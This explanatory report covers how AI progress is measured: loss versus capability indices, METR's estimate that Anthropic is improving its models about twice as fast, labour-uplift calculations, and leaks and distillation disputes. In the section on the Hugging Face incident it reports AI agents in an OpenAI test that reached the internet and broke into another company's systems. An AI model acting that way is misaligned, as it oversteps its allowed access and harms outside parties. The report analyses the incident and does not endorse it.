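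Compute figures can't show when OpenAI found those methods. To find out, the company would have to train models with its best recipe from, say, each quarter since early 2024, using the same amount of compute for each. If the backlog explanation is right, the recipes should improve fairly steadily, including in the years when released models did not. If research itself sped up, most of the improvement should appear in the latest recipes.

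Outsiders can test the backlog explanation only by waiting to see whether loss keeps falling this fast, which may not take long. At 0.156 a year, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with 2.7 years at the old rate of 0.022. If the explanation is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, the explanation gets much harder to defend. One more good model soon would be weak evidence either way, because OpenAI already has an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra.

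### Similar loss, very different ability

Loss fails most clearly as a measure of capability in the comparison between GPT-4o and o3. Their losses are 0.904 and 0.902, but they score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to both Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and oaoage. At the usual 14 points a year, that gap is more than a year and a half of frontier progress. Much of the gap came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the developer measures the loss. The first reasoning model in the series, o1, had the same loss as GPT-4o and scored 142.5.

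Loss can even rank models in the wrong order. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores lower, at 137. Loss has a smaller problem with Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5 to 3.7, have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Among models without extensive reasoning training, lower loss does seem to help. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. If that relationship held, an annual fall in loss of 0.156 would add about 56 points a year to the score, four times the usual rate. Scores have not risen nearly that fast. One pair of models is weak evidence for the relationship, but the mismatch is large enough to need explaining.

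METR researchers suggested an explanation in a note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. A model's benchmark results depend on how well its base model predicts text and how effectively it uses many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. OpenAI's models have relied on these two abilities in different proportions over time. In 2024 and 2025, better use of tokens could have raised scores while loss hardly moved. In 2026, better base models could have become the main source of improvement, with the overall pace on the index staying about the same. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and the note had less review than its full reports.

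If the hypothesis is right, loss alone is a misleading warning sign. An observer watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed the speed-up in capability scores that came with reasoning models, then seen a dramatic break in 2026 when the broad indices had none. The break would still be worth investigating, since a stronger base model may make later reinforcement learning more effective. That benefit could take several months to appear in the scores.

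### How much progress continues at a fixed loss

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their base model's loss stays the same. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight base model on a text and calculate its loss, so this analysis doesn't require the developers' help. All the test text was newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorised it. Ivanov also adjusted for differences between tokenizers.

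The analysis predicts a model's ECI score from two numbers, the loss of its base model and its release date. The coefficient on the date is the yearly improvement at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points, while the best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall:

6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 52%

The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%. Roughly half of the progress on the open-weight frontier would therefore have happened without any improvement in loss. The two numbers account for 90% of the variation in scores. Changing the details of the method made little difference to the estimate, but using only one company's models could move it more.

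This share is probably too low for periods that include a new kind of post-training. Every model in the sample already used reasoning, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing it. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, but o3 came out 11 months later and scored 22 points higher. That is a rate of 24 points a year, more than three times Ivanov's.

The result may also not carry over to closed frontier models. Ivanov calculates that if it did, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Developers would have more reason to improve everything the limit didn't cover, so past progress at fixed loss could easily underestimate their progress under a limit.

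### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees with much of the case for measuring loss and calls it "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He disagrees with using it to decide when developers should slow down. According to oaoage's summary of his reply, loss doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can shift the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit based on loss would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

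The GPT-4o and o3 comparison strongly supports the first objection. Ivanov's extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z illustrates the second. The model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite on text with such a token, even if it is otherwise very capable. Real manipulation would be subtler. For example, a company that wanted to look slow could pick test code its new models handle badly, and outsiders without access to the test set would struggle to notice.

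The objection about dangerous incentives applies to limits, but only weakly to publishing the data, because a company can report its loss every quarter without promising to keep it above a particular value. Don't Worry About the Vase argues that every leading developer, including Google, should report its loss quarterly, even if the numbers aren't yet comparable between companies. Early warning depends mostly on changes within one company.

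Anthropic plans to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover what loss leaves out, but they are harder to define precisely than loss, which has an exact formula. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research, for example, still depend heavily on staff judgements. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and keep supporting outside evaluators. A useful quarterly disclosure would pair each base model's loss on an unchanged test set with its training compute and the finished model's ECI score. An observer could then tell a larger training run from a better training recipe, and see whether either had made the finished model more capable.

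## Working out how much of a speed-up is due to AI

Help from AI is only one reason a developer's capability scores might start rising faster. The company may also have hired faster, given its researchers more chips or found a new training method. Even ordinary progress looks fast after a slow year. To work out how much of the speed-up is due to AI, an observer has to estimate how fast the company would have moved without it, which nobody can measure directly.

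A factor that grows at the same rate before and after a trend break can't explain the break. Anthropic was already adding staff and computing power quickly before its scores began rising faster in late 2025, so the old trend includes the effect of that growth. Staff or computing power could explain the change only if they started growing faster than before.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most detailed attempt so far to work out how much of a speed-up is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

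They didn't test Anthropic's unreleased models themselves, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, but they saw the models' scores and the dates when most staff got access, neither of which is in public data.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024:

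| Analysis | New pace relative to old |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis | 1.9× |
| 95% interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8× |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2×, but 1.3× or 3× would be no surprise |

The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would leave almost no acceleration to explain.

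METR offers two possible explanations for why the ratio is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case adding the competitors' models could distort the comparison. These explanations lead to different conclusions, and the public figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

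METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff didn't agree on AI's share.

Together, the two headline figures imply a progress multiplier below 2. If the pace of progress rises from 1 to 2 and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 and progress without it would run at 1.2. The multiplier is then 2/1.2, or about 1.7. With the same 80% share, an overall pace of 1.3 would give a multiplier of about 1.2, and a pace of 3 would give about 2.1.

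### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of METR's best evidence on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

The redactions matter more for the cause of the speed-up than for its size. Outsiders can debate the AECI trend because the scores are public, but they can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence METR used to weigh the competing explanations. One researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, and Anthropic redacted what it was.

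METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), but the analysis of the bottlenecks is not public either.

METR controlled its own conclusions and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role with Anthropic and declined a job offer during those talks, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. This gives little reason to doubt METR's honesty, but the public still has to trust its judgement on the main question.

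### A jump or a steeper trend

A single large model could produce much of the apparent acceleration. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may have used more training compute than its trend implied. The model reportedly belonged to a new class, larger than the company's Opus models. If the extra compute explains the jump, progress should return to a slower pace with later models.

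The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump being the whole explanation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could be read as a step up at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. But scores kept rising quickly after the step in the newer internal models. Including those models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

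A jump and a steeper trend can also occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to refit METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and a change of slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times if the change came ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. The fits use few models, and two of the unreleased ones appear to be different versions of models that Anthropic released. Even so, allowing for a jump removes a good part of the acceleration in these fits, but not all of it.

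The timing also makes it unlikely that AI explains the whole change. Researchers take time to learn how to use a new model, and their discoveries take time to reach the next one. Yet AECI began rising faster around October 2025, when AI had much less effect on Anthropic's work than it did later. According to Kwa, code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the fourth quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. This fits the code figures better than an immediate doubling would, but the AECI scores are too noisy to confirm it.

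### From doubled progress to labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra works out how much in three steps.

The calculation starts with the two sources of effective compute, which are training compute and algorithmic progress. Set the old pace of progress to 1, and let algorithms supply a share s of it. Training compute supplies the other 1 − s. If progress doubles while training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to supply everything else:

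2 − (1 − s) = 1 + s

They used to supply s, so algorithmic progress must now run this many times as fast:

(1 + s)/s = 1 + 1/s

To double the overall pace on their own, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast as before if they supplied half the old progress, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two thirds. For an overall pace m times the old one, they have to improve 1 + (m − 1)/s times as fast, where s is their share of the old progress.

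The second step converts algorithmic progress into labour. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally:

research speed = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its old trend, labour must be 9 times as effective for research to run 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for the speed-up in algorithmic progress, to allow for uncertainty about its size and how much of it is due to AI. Squaring that range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

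Squaring also magnifies any error in the measured acceleration. The table applies the same formulas to other values from METR's assessment, assuming that AI caused the whole speed-up:

| Overall pace | Algorithmic progress, s = ½ | Labour uplift, s = ½ | Algorithmic progress, s = ⅔ | Labour uplift, s = ⅔ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 1.45× | 2.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
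| 2× | 3× | 9× | 2.5× | 6.3× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 4× | 16× |

METR's range of unsurprising results therefore runs from a doubling of researchers' speed to a 25-fold increase. Crediting AI with only 80% of the speed-up lowers these figures. For a doubled pace and s = ½, algorithms would supply 0.7 without AI and 1.5 with it, or 2.1 times as much. Squaring that ratio gives an uplift of about 4.6. With s = ⅔, the uplift is about 3.7.

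Cotra's last step raises the estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Both still grow at about the old rate, so AI has to provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace.

Suppose, as an invented example, that each year of algorithmic progress at the old pace makes further progress require 1.5 times as much research input, and that normal growth in staff and chips exactly covers the increase. Six months at 2.5 times the old pace use up 1.25 years' worth of discoveries, 0.75 years more than usual. AI then has to make up for a further increase in required research input, by a factor of 1.5<sup>0.75</sup>, or 1.36. Squaring that gives a factor of 1.8 in labour, so the required uplift rises from 6.3 to about 11. After a full year, it would be about 21.

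Cotra calls the figure of 10 very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff report informally. That agreement means little because the 12-fold figure comes from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and Brinsa reports that METR treated them as very loose evidence. The calculation behind the figure of 10 could be right about the direction and still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

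### Extra compute for experiments

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute stays on its old trend, but a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have increased research compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule this out, because chips for experiments are a separate input.

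Redwood Research's formula, research speed = uplift<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>, shows how much extra experiment compute could matter. To make research 2.5 times as fast with experiment compute on its old trend, AI would need to provide an uplift of 5.3. If compute rises in proportion to the uplift, an uplift of 2.5 is enough. Without the extra compute, that uplift would make research only 1.66 times as fast, so AI's direct help accounts for 0.66 of the 1.5 increase, or 44%. That fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

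Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the company hasn't published the figures that would confirm it. If Anthropic moved chips to research because AI could now write far more experiments, AI indirectly caused part of the increase, so the share of the speed-up due to AI depends on whether indirect effects count. Separating AI's direct effect from the effect of extra compute still matters for predicting progress, because chips are limited. An acceleration that needs ever more research compute is easier to slow down, which is why Tadepalli thinks the result favours rules that restrict that compute.

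### Whether reinforcement learning explains the doubling

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, raises a more serious challenge. The public index's pace doubled in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, but when nostalgebraist looked at each company separately, the speed-up was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their pace roughly doubled. This later speed-up is visible even in the public index.

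Each company therefore seems to have doubled its pace once. If large-scale reinforcement learning had doubled Anthropic's pace and AI assistance had then doubled it again, Anthropic would be moving at four times its old pace, but it isn't. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning as OpenAI, only later. Nobody credited the 2024 speed-up to coding agents, because they weren't good enough then.

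The unreleased models count against a one-time jump, but nostalgebraist describes a lasting change of slope, like OpenAI's, so they don't refute this reading. METR's finding on training compute is also less decisive than it seems, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the old rate.

METR's view that the causes changed over time is a better answer. As Cotra summarises it, the pace may have picked up for several reasons, but AI is probably most of the reason it is still fast. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute can't keep growing forever, and dprkay suspects it is already too high to double again. Without a new source of progress, the pace might have fallen back, so AI assistance could be keeping it up without producing a second visible break. This is plausible, but METR's reasons for believing it are redacted.

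OpenAI's record doesn't quite fit the AI explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use strong coding agents, so if such agents had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI's pace should have risen a lot too. But nostalgebraist finds only one speed-up at OpenAI, in 2024, and a roughly steady pace after that.

Future scores should help show which explanation is right. If reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's acceleration, the company's pace should stay near its new level or slow down. If AI assistance is now the main cause and keeps improving, progress should accelerate again at both companies. For now, nostalgebraist's explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration at least as well as METR's does. METR's 80% figure deserves some weight because its staff saw data on both causes, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

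### What researchers report about themselves

Surveys are the most direct way to estimate labour uplift, but probably the least reliable. In METR's 2026 survey of AI use, the median respondent thought AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and its speed by 3. Asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

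Anthropic's staff give higher figures. An earlier survey of heavy users found a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to a thread quoted by the LessWrong user wunan, who suspected that people were overestimating. Kwa reports that the median in another Anthropic survey was 4 by March 2026. The average in the October polls was 12. Different groups answered different questions, so these numbers don't form a proper trend.

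Small samples make the surveys even less reliable. The staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report had few respondents and coarse answer options. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, which can change the result in such a small survey.

People also tend to judge AI by the tasks where they use it. If AI makes a task ten times faster but that task used to take up a tenth of someone's week, the whole week's work goes just 1.1 times as fast. Someone who remembers the time saved on that task could easily report a much larger figure. Researchers also have to imagine how they would work without AI, which gets harder as their old habits disappear.

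### What the eightfold increase in code implies

Anthropic's code count doesn't rely on people's impressions. Kwa used it to make a basic estimate of a 2.8-fold labour uplift, and found that how easily extra code can replace other work, such as planning experiments, makes surprisingly little difference to the estimate.

If code is a poor substitute for other research, staff should use AI to finish their coding sooner and spend the saved time on other research. To produce eight times as much code in fewer hours, they would have to write it about 23 times as fast, for an uplift of 2.75. If code is a very good substitute, they should spend almost all their time coding. They would then need to write code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount, for an uplift of 3.07. The two effects nearly cancel because the increase in code happens to be close to eightfold.

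The estimate is more sensitive to the value of the code. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2.

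Nate Rush, who commented on Kwa's draft, would reduce the count further. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy as human code and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 under Kwa's basic formula. One of Kwa's own examples of code that people would never have written by hand is a tool that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

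If AI also made the rest of a researcher's job 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, which seems a reasonable middle value, but the code count is consistent with anything from around 1.6 to more than 3.

### Trials that compare work with and without AI

A randomised trial is the best way to avoid relying on self-assessment or crude code counts. In 2025, METR recruited experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Simon Willison's Weblog reports that the developers took 19% longer with AI. Kwa notes that they thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

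That result is now a poor guide to the size of the uplift. The developers used early-2025 models and worked on large projects they already knew well, so AI had less to add. The trial remains the best evidence that people overestimate how much AI helps them, but nobody has shown that the error is as large with current models.

METR tried to update the trial and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that newer models probably do speed developers up. But the method no longer worked properly. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason (METR, 2026).

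Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them but doesn't help with the rest. AI cuts the total from ten hours to eight, a speed-up of 1.25. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no effect. Developers had also begun running agents on several tasks at once. If two one-hour tasks run side by side, a trial that times them separately counts two hours when only one has passed.

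METR therefore thinks its later estimate is probably a lower bound. The bias should grow as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it. The problem would be worse in a trial inside an AI company, where staff have the best models and are under pressure to use them.

### Putting the estimates in the same units

Surveys, code counts and trials measure labour, while METR's assessment of Anthropic measures the pace of progress. The table uses Redwood Research's formula to convert one into the other, in which larger training runs account for a third of progress.

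| Evidence | Date | Labour uplift at face value | Progress multiplier | Main bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's developer trial | Early 2025 | 0.84× | 0.94× | Old models and unusually experienced developers |
| METR's survey of AI use | March 2026 | 2× | 1.3× | Self-assessment, probably too high |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | 4× | 1.8× | Self-assessment, probably too high |
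| Code count with Rush's discounts | Second quarter of 2026 | 1.6× | 1.2× | Leaves out help with other work |
| Code count, Kwa's central estimate | Second quarter of 2026 | 2.5× | 1.4× | Value of the extra code is uncertain |
| Anthropic's Slack polls | October 2026 | 12× | 2.9× | Informal votes on personal speed |

The estimates for spring 2026 range from 1.2 to 1.8, and METR's October assessment implies about 1.7. The two are compatible because AI improved in between. But most of the earlier evidence is equally consistent with a much smaller contribution from AI. The October polls are the outlier, because a 12-fold uplift would have almost tripled the pace of progress, while AECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before in METR's main analysis.

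### Measuring automation more directly

Uplift estimates leave out improvements in judgement. Researchers who work faster can still choose bad experiments, and choosing better ones saves both time and compute. Researchers could test judgement by having models design experiments and draw conclusions while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, then comparing how much compute models and human experts need to reach the same result.

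If a model needed half as much experiment compute as people do, using it for all of a company's research would be like doubling the company's experiment compute. Under Redwood's formula, research would go about 1.4 times as fast, even if the model saved no labour. That would also weaken the argument that scarce chips hold back AI-driven research. But short test tasks can't represent a months-long research programme, so they could overstate the gain in real work.

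Automation measures track how much work people hand to AI, but not what that work achieves. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that its research will be almost fully automated by the end of 2027. Narayanan, in a Substack note on Anthropic's automation chart, objects that delegating tasks doesn't necessarily speed up progress. Many software teams now have AI write almost all their code, yet they release products only moderately faster, and the benefit to users is unclear. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck because the work between well-defined tasks is hard to specify.

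METR's interviews support part of this view. Staff reported "signs of life" in more autonomous research, but AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. But people can remain necessary and still work several times faster. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now try many more of them.

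Chan and colleagues propose metrics that would help connect automation to its effects, including how researchers divide their time and how much of a company's research budget goes to compute instead of staff. Time records would improve the code-based estimate by showing whether people write more code because they work faster or because they spend more hours on it. Budget shares would show whether research compute grew along with AI use, as Tadepalli assumes. Both metrics can still mislead; for example, a company may buy more chips for reasons unrelated to automation.

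A developer could better estimate the causal effect by giving each new internal model to a random half of its research teams a few weeks early. Comparing the teams' validated improvements, with equal experiment compute, would avoid the bias from people choosing which tasks to submit. This would probably underestimate the effect, because teams share discoveries and need time to learn a new model's strengths, but it would still be better evidence than asking the teams how much faster they feel.

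## Recording leaks and what they reveal

Leaks are one of the few ways outsiders learn early about models that developers are still using privately, and such news can be a sign of faster progress at the frontier. Some leaks also give other developers a model's weights, or enough of its outputs to train on, which helps them get closer to the frontier without advancing it.

### Twelve days' notice of Claude Mythos

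The public first heard about Claude Mythos on the evening of 26 March 2026. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a searchable public data store, along with nearly 3,000 other unpublished files. Two outside security researchers had found the documents separately, and Anthropic confirmed to Fortune that it was testing the model with a few customers.

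The official announcement followed on 7 April, so the leak gave 12 days' notice. Willison (2026) noted that day, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, that only a small group of partners got access even then. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February. Without the leak, the public would have learned of the model 42 days after that date instead of 30.

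According to the draft, the model achieved "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Fortune's account gives no figures, so nobody could compare the model with a trend. But the draft also placed the model in a new tier that was larger than Opus and more expensive to run, so a careful reader in March could have suspected that a bigger model explained part of the jump. Mythos Preview turned out to be roughly on trend on the public ECI, so anyone who took the leak as proof of acceleration would have overreacted.

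Anthropic had another leak within days. Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that the company had exposed the code of Claude Code, the program developers use to code with its models. That code is useful to competitors but is poor evidence of how strong the next model will be.

### What the Hugging Face incident showed

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI test reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased model did most of it, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, also took part. Outsiders learned about the unreleased model in stages:

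| Date | What the public learned | Days since the break-in began |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 July | An AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, but nobody there knew which model | 5 |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's, and one model was unreleased and "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 |
| 28 July | The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release | 17 |
| 26 August | It was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 |

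The first row comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the next two from a statement that OpenAI (2026) updated during its review, and the last from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Hugging Face waited ten days to hear that OpenAI's models were responsible for the incident (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). For most of that time, OpenAI didn't know either. It began investigating after a security alert on 19 July and traced the incident to its models on 20 July, so a rule requiring developers to report such incidents within a day of discovering them would barely have helped.

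Such a rule might have helped more in the spring. Agents gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. OpenAI says the people who handled a related security incident in July weren't aware of its significance. OpenAI published this account three months after the event.

The incident confirmed that OpenAI had a stronger model than the public did, but didn't show how much stronger. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that apply to public users, and the agents used huge amounts of computation and shared their discoveries. GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced one of the attacks, so some of the ability was already public. OpenAI's two accounts include no benchmark scores for the unreleased model.

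The OpenAI prototype was about the same scale as a public model, whereas Mythos was bigger than its predecessors. The prototype's extra ability is therefore more likely to have come from better or longer training than from a larger model, although "scale" is vague and OpenAI hasn't published the training compute.

### How far public models trail internal ones

Two Anthropic models give a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, and the company released Claude Fable 5, which has a similar ECI score, in June. The public therefore waited 14 to 18 weeks for a model of that strength. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier gains 4 or 5 points in that time. The true gap could be smaller, because the February version was probably weaker than the one Anthropic announced.

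A constant gap delays every score equally, so it doesn't affect the measured pace of progress, but a changing gap does. Suppose developers go from holding models back for 15 weeks to 25 weeks over a year. The public scores from that year would cover only 42 weeks of progress, so a true pace of 14 points a year would look like 11. If they then cleared the backlog, public scores would rise faster even though research hadn't sped up.

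Research prototypes are harder to account for, because a model that is never released doesn't appear in the public series. METR could include some unreleased models when it assessed Anthropic, but most observers can't. When a leak reveals such a model, observers should ask the developer for the date staff first used it, its training compute and its score on a standard index. With those facts, they could add the model to the trend.

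### Leaked weights in 2023 and 2024

The models in the two best-known leaks of model weights were well behind the frontier. Meta began giving its LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Hobbyists could then run and modify the models. Meta released the stronger Llama 2 for anyone to download that July, so the leak gave the public models of this kind about four and a half months early. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, less than two weeks after the leak.

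In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model with 70 billion parameters to Hugging Face. Within days, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of one of the company's customers. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, whose weights were already public. The leak did not give competitors the means to match the best models, and it is not good evidence that leaked weights help them catch up faster.

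A theft of frontier weights could have a much bigger effect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the American research organisation RAND, considers thieves ranging from amateurs, through criminal groups and insiders, to the most capable state intelligence services. Weights are worth stealing because running a stolen copy costs a tiny fraction of the compute, data and research that went into producing them. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers made the files public, but an intelligence service would have good reason to keep a theft secret, so the most important thefts may never become public.

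### Distillation campaigns in 2026

A company can distil a competitor's model by training its own on enough of the competitor's answers, without stealing the weights. Companies legitimately distil their own models, but the large American developers forbid customers to use the technique to build competing ones. In 2026, these developers accused Chinese companies of using fake accounts to get around the rules.

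In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had replied when TechInformed covered the story. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of collecting another 28.8 million.

The September figures were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them. The last column divides each total by the length of the period:

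| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals are not comparable because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily average is more than three times as high. The exchanges also served different purposes. Zhipu used many of its requests to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Moonshot used Claude to answer its own customers.

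Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days and passed off the answers as coming from its Kimi models. If a tester's questions were among those forwarded, the score would partly measure Claude, making it an unreliable guide to how far behind Moonshot is. Testers can avoid this by running the open-weight version of Kimi on their own machines.

### Accusations and replies over Kimi K3

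The most public dispute is about Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July. Six days later, Reuters (2026) reported that White House technology official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers said there was no evidence for the claim, and that some credited K3's technical innovations.

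The US government named Fable 5 again in September, when NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) said that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of Fable 5 data to train K3. Anthropic's own September account gives little support to this claim. Anthropic says that the vast majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus, and that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. That case appears to be an abandoned attempt by Zhipu. Moonshot could still have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller, a practice Anthropic describes at other companies.

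Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, at most 45 days before K3 came out. Pretraining a model as large as K3 probably takes longer than that, so Fable's answers could have contributed only to the later stages of its training.

The agencies' list for DeepSeek has a clearer problem with dates. They say DeepSeek used models including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 to train R1 and V3, in a campaign that ended in mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, before either of those models, and GPT-5 did not come out until August. The claim might make sense for later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the agencies don't distinguish between versions. The advisory is better evidence that several American companies have seen distillation than it is evidence of which data went into which model.

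China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China also threatened countermeasures if the US tried to constrain its models. Academics at Fudan University (2026) interpreted an earlier White House memo as an attempt to keep access to AI in line with American interests.

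Alibaba didn't respond when the Chinese newspaper Global Times asked for comment on Anthropic's June accusation. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a widely adopted technique. SenseTime was one of the companies that Anthropic accused three months later.

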